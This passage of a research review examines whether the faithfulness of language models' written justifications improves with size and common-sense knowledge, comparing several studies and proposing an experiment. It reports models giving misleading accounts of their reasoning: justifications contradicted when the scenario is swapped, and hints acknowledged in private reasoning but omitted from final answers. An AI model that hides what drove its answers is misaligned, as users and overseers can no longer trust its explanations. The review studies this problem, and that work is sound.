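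Inconsistent answers also limit the score, because an observer can't reliably predict an answer that varies from run to run, even with a perfect justification. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the researchers estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

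The seventh dataset consists of moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people. In one case, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and justified this with a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. More knowledge about cars or pedestrians would not have made the first justification faithful.

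### Hints that go unmentioned

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports almost no relation between model size and faithfulness. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed that answer was right. When a hint changed a model's answer, another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

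The share of influenced answers that included an acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation (R² = 0.07). Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

But the R² of 0.07 depends on how Young measured size. Many of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Young counted only those. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 84.9%, therefore counts as a 5.1-billion-parameter model even though it has 117 billion in total. If we use total parameters, the published figures give an R² of about 0.55 for the 11 models whose sizes are public. Faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the questions without hints, with a correlation of about 0.69. With so few models from so many companies, we can't tell from either figure what caused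 the differences, but the study is much weaker evidence against a trend than the R² of 0.07 suggests.

Another of its results is a bigger problem for the idea that missing knowledge causes unfaithfulness. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude and can pick up a reference to a hint that the model goes on to reject. Still, the models often had the information, because they wrote about the hint in their reasoning and then left it out of the text that a user would read.

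Two other studies found no positive trend. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither detect nor rule out a relation between size and self-consistency in their 11 models, although chat models were more self-consistent than their base models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites Matton and colleagues as finding a negative trend, but they tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

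### Why the results differ

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also notes conflicting findings on size and accuracy, and suggests that existing measures may be too simple. These studies use the word "faithful" for quite different things:

| Study | What counts as faithful | Tasks | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Writing out the reasoning changes the answer | Multiple choice | Mostly falls above 13 billion parameters |
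| Siegel and colleagues | The justification mentions the words that mattered | Commonsense tasks | Rises |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit reverses its answer | Film reviews and e-SNLI | Rises, then levels off |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | The justification helps predict related answers | Mostly tabular predictions | Rises in small open models, unclear in proprietary ones |
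| Young | The reasoning acknowledges a hint | Exam questions | Depends on how size is measured |
| Matton and colleagues | The justification cites the factors that mattered | Social bias and medicine | Negative, with three models |

The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that immediately answers a ComVE question correctly and cites the right word will count as faithful on Siegel and colleagues' measure but unfaithful on Lanham and colleagues'.

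Some tests also yield less evidence as models improve. A hint reveals something about faithfulness only if it changes the answer. If a model follows 40 of 100 hints, a tester has 40 justifications to examine, but if a better model follows only one, the tester has just one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. The remaining cases may also be unusual, since the questions on which a strong model still follows the hint are probably harder than those on which a weak model does. A difference between the two models' faithfulness rates could then be partly due to the questions.

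Stored knowledge can also distort the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model may still predict a review's sentiment after testers remove every word that expresses it. A test that deletes the words cited in a justification would then count the justification as unfaithful. Larger models may be more prone to this if they are better at guessing from the remaining text.

Larger models also tend to follow instructions better, write more clearly and give more consistent answers, and any of these could raise a faithfulness score even if common sense did not improve. Training matters too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested versions of the Olmo 3 model saved at different points in its training and found signs that faithfulness increases during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant without changing its size.

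### Separating common sense from size

None of these studies changed how much common sense a model had while keeping its size the same. Researchers could do this by training a small model on a set of everyday facts, as Guan and colleagues did with GPT-2, and by removing the same facts from a large model. They would then ask all the models questions that depend on those facts. These invented rates of unfaithful justifications show what the two explanations predict:

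| Model | If missing common sense is the cause | If something else about size is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 40% |
| Small, with the facts added | 20% | 40% |
| Large, with the facts removed | 40% | 20% |
| Large | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, the researchers would have to check that the justifications had become less faithful and not just less true, because a model that has lost a fact may base its answer on a false reason and report that reason accurately.

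Removing facts could damage other abilities, so the experiment would need a control. For a related test, Bentham and colleagues propose finding the parameters that store each step of a model's written reasoning, altering them, and comparing the effect on the answer with the effect of altering random parameters. Researchers could similarly remove unrelated facts from another copy of the large model and check that its justifications were no less faithful than before.

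NSG would be a good measure for this experiment because it doesn't rely on tricking the model, but it would have to be applied carefully to commonsense questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the example of a model that compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. An observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful justification won't help if the observer doesn't know what the model has learned about the weight of a dollar bill. The related questions would therefore have to depend on the same facts as the originals, so that a wrong prediction reflected a poor justification and not the observer's ignorance of what the model had learned.
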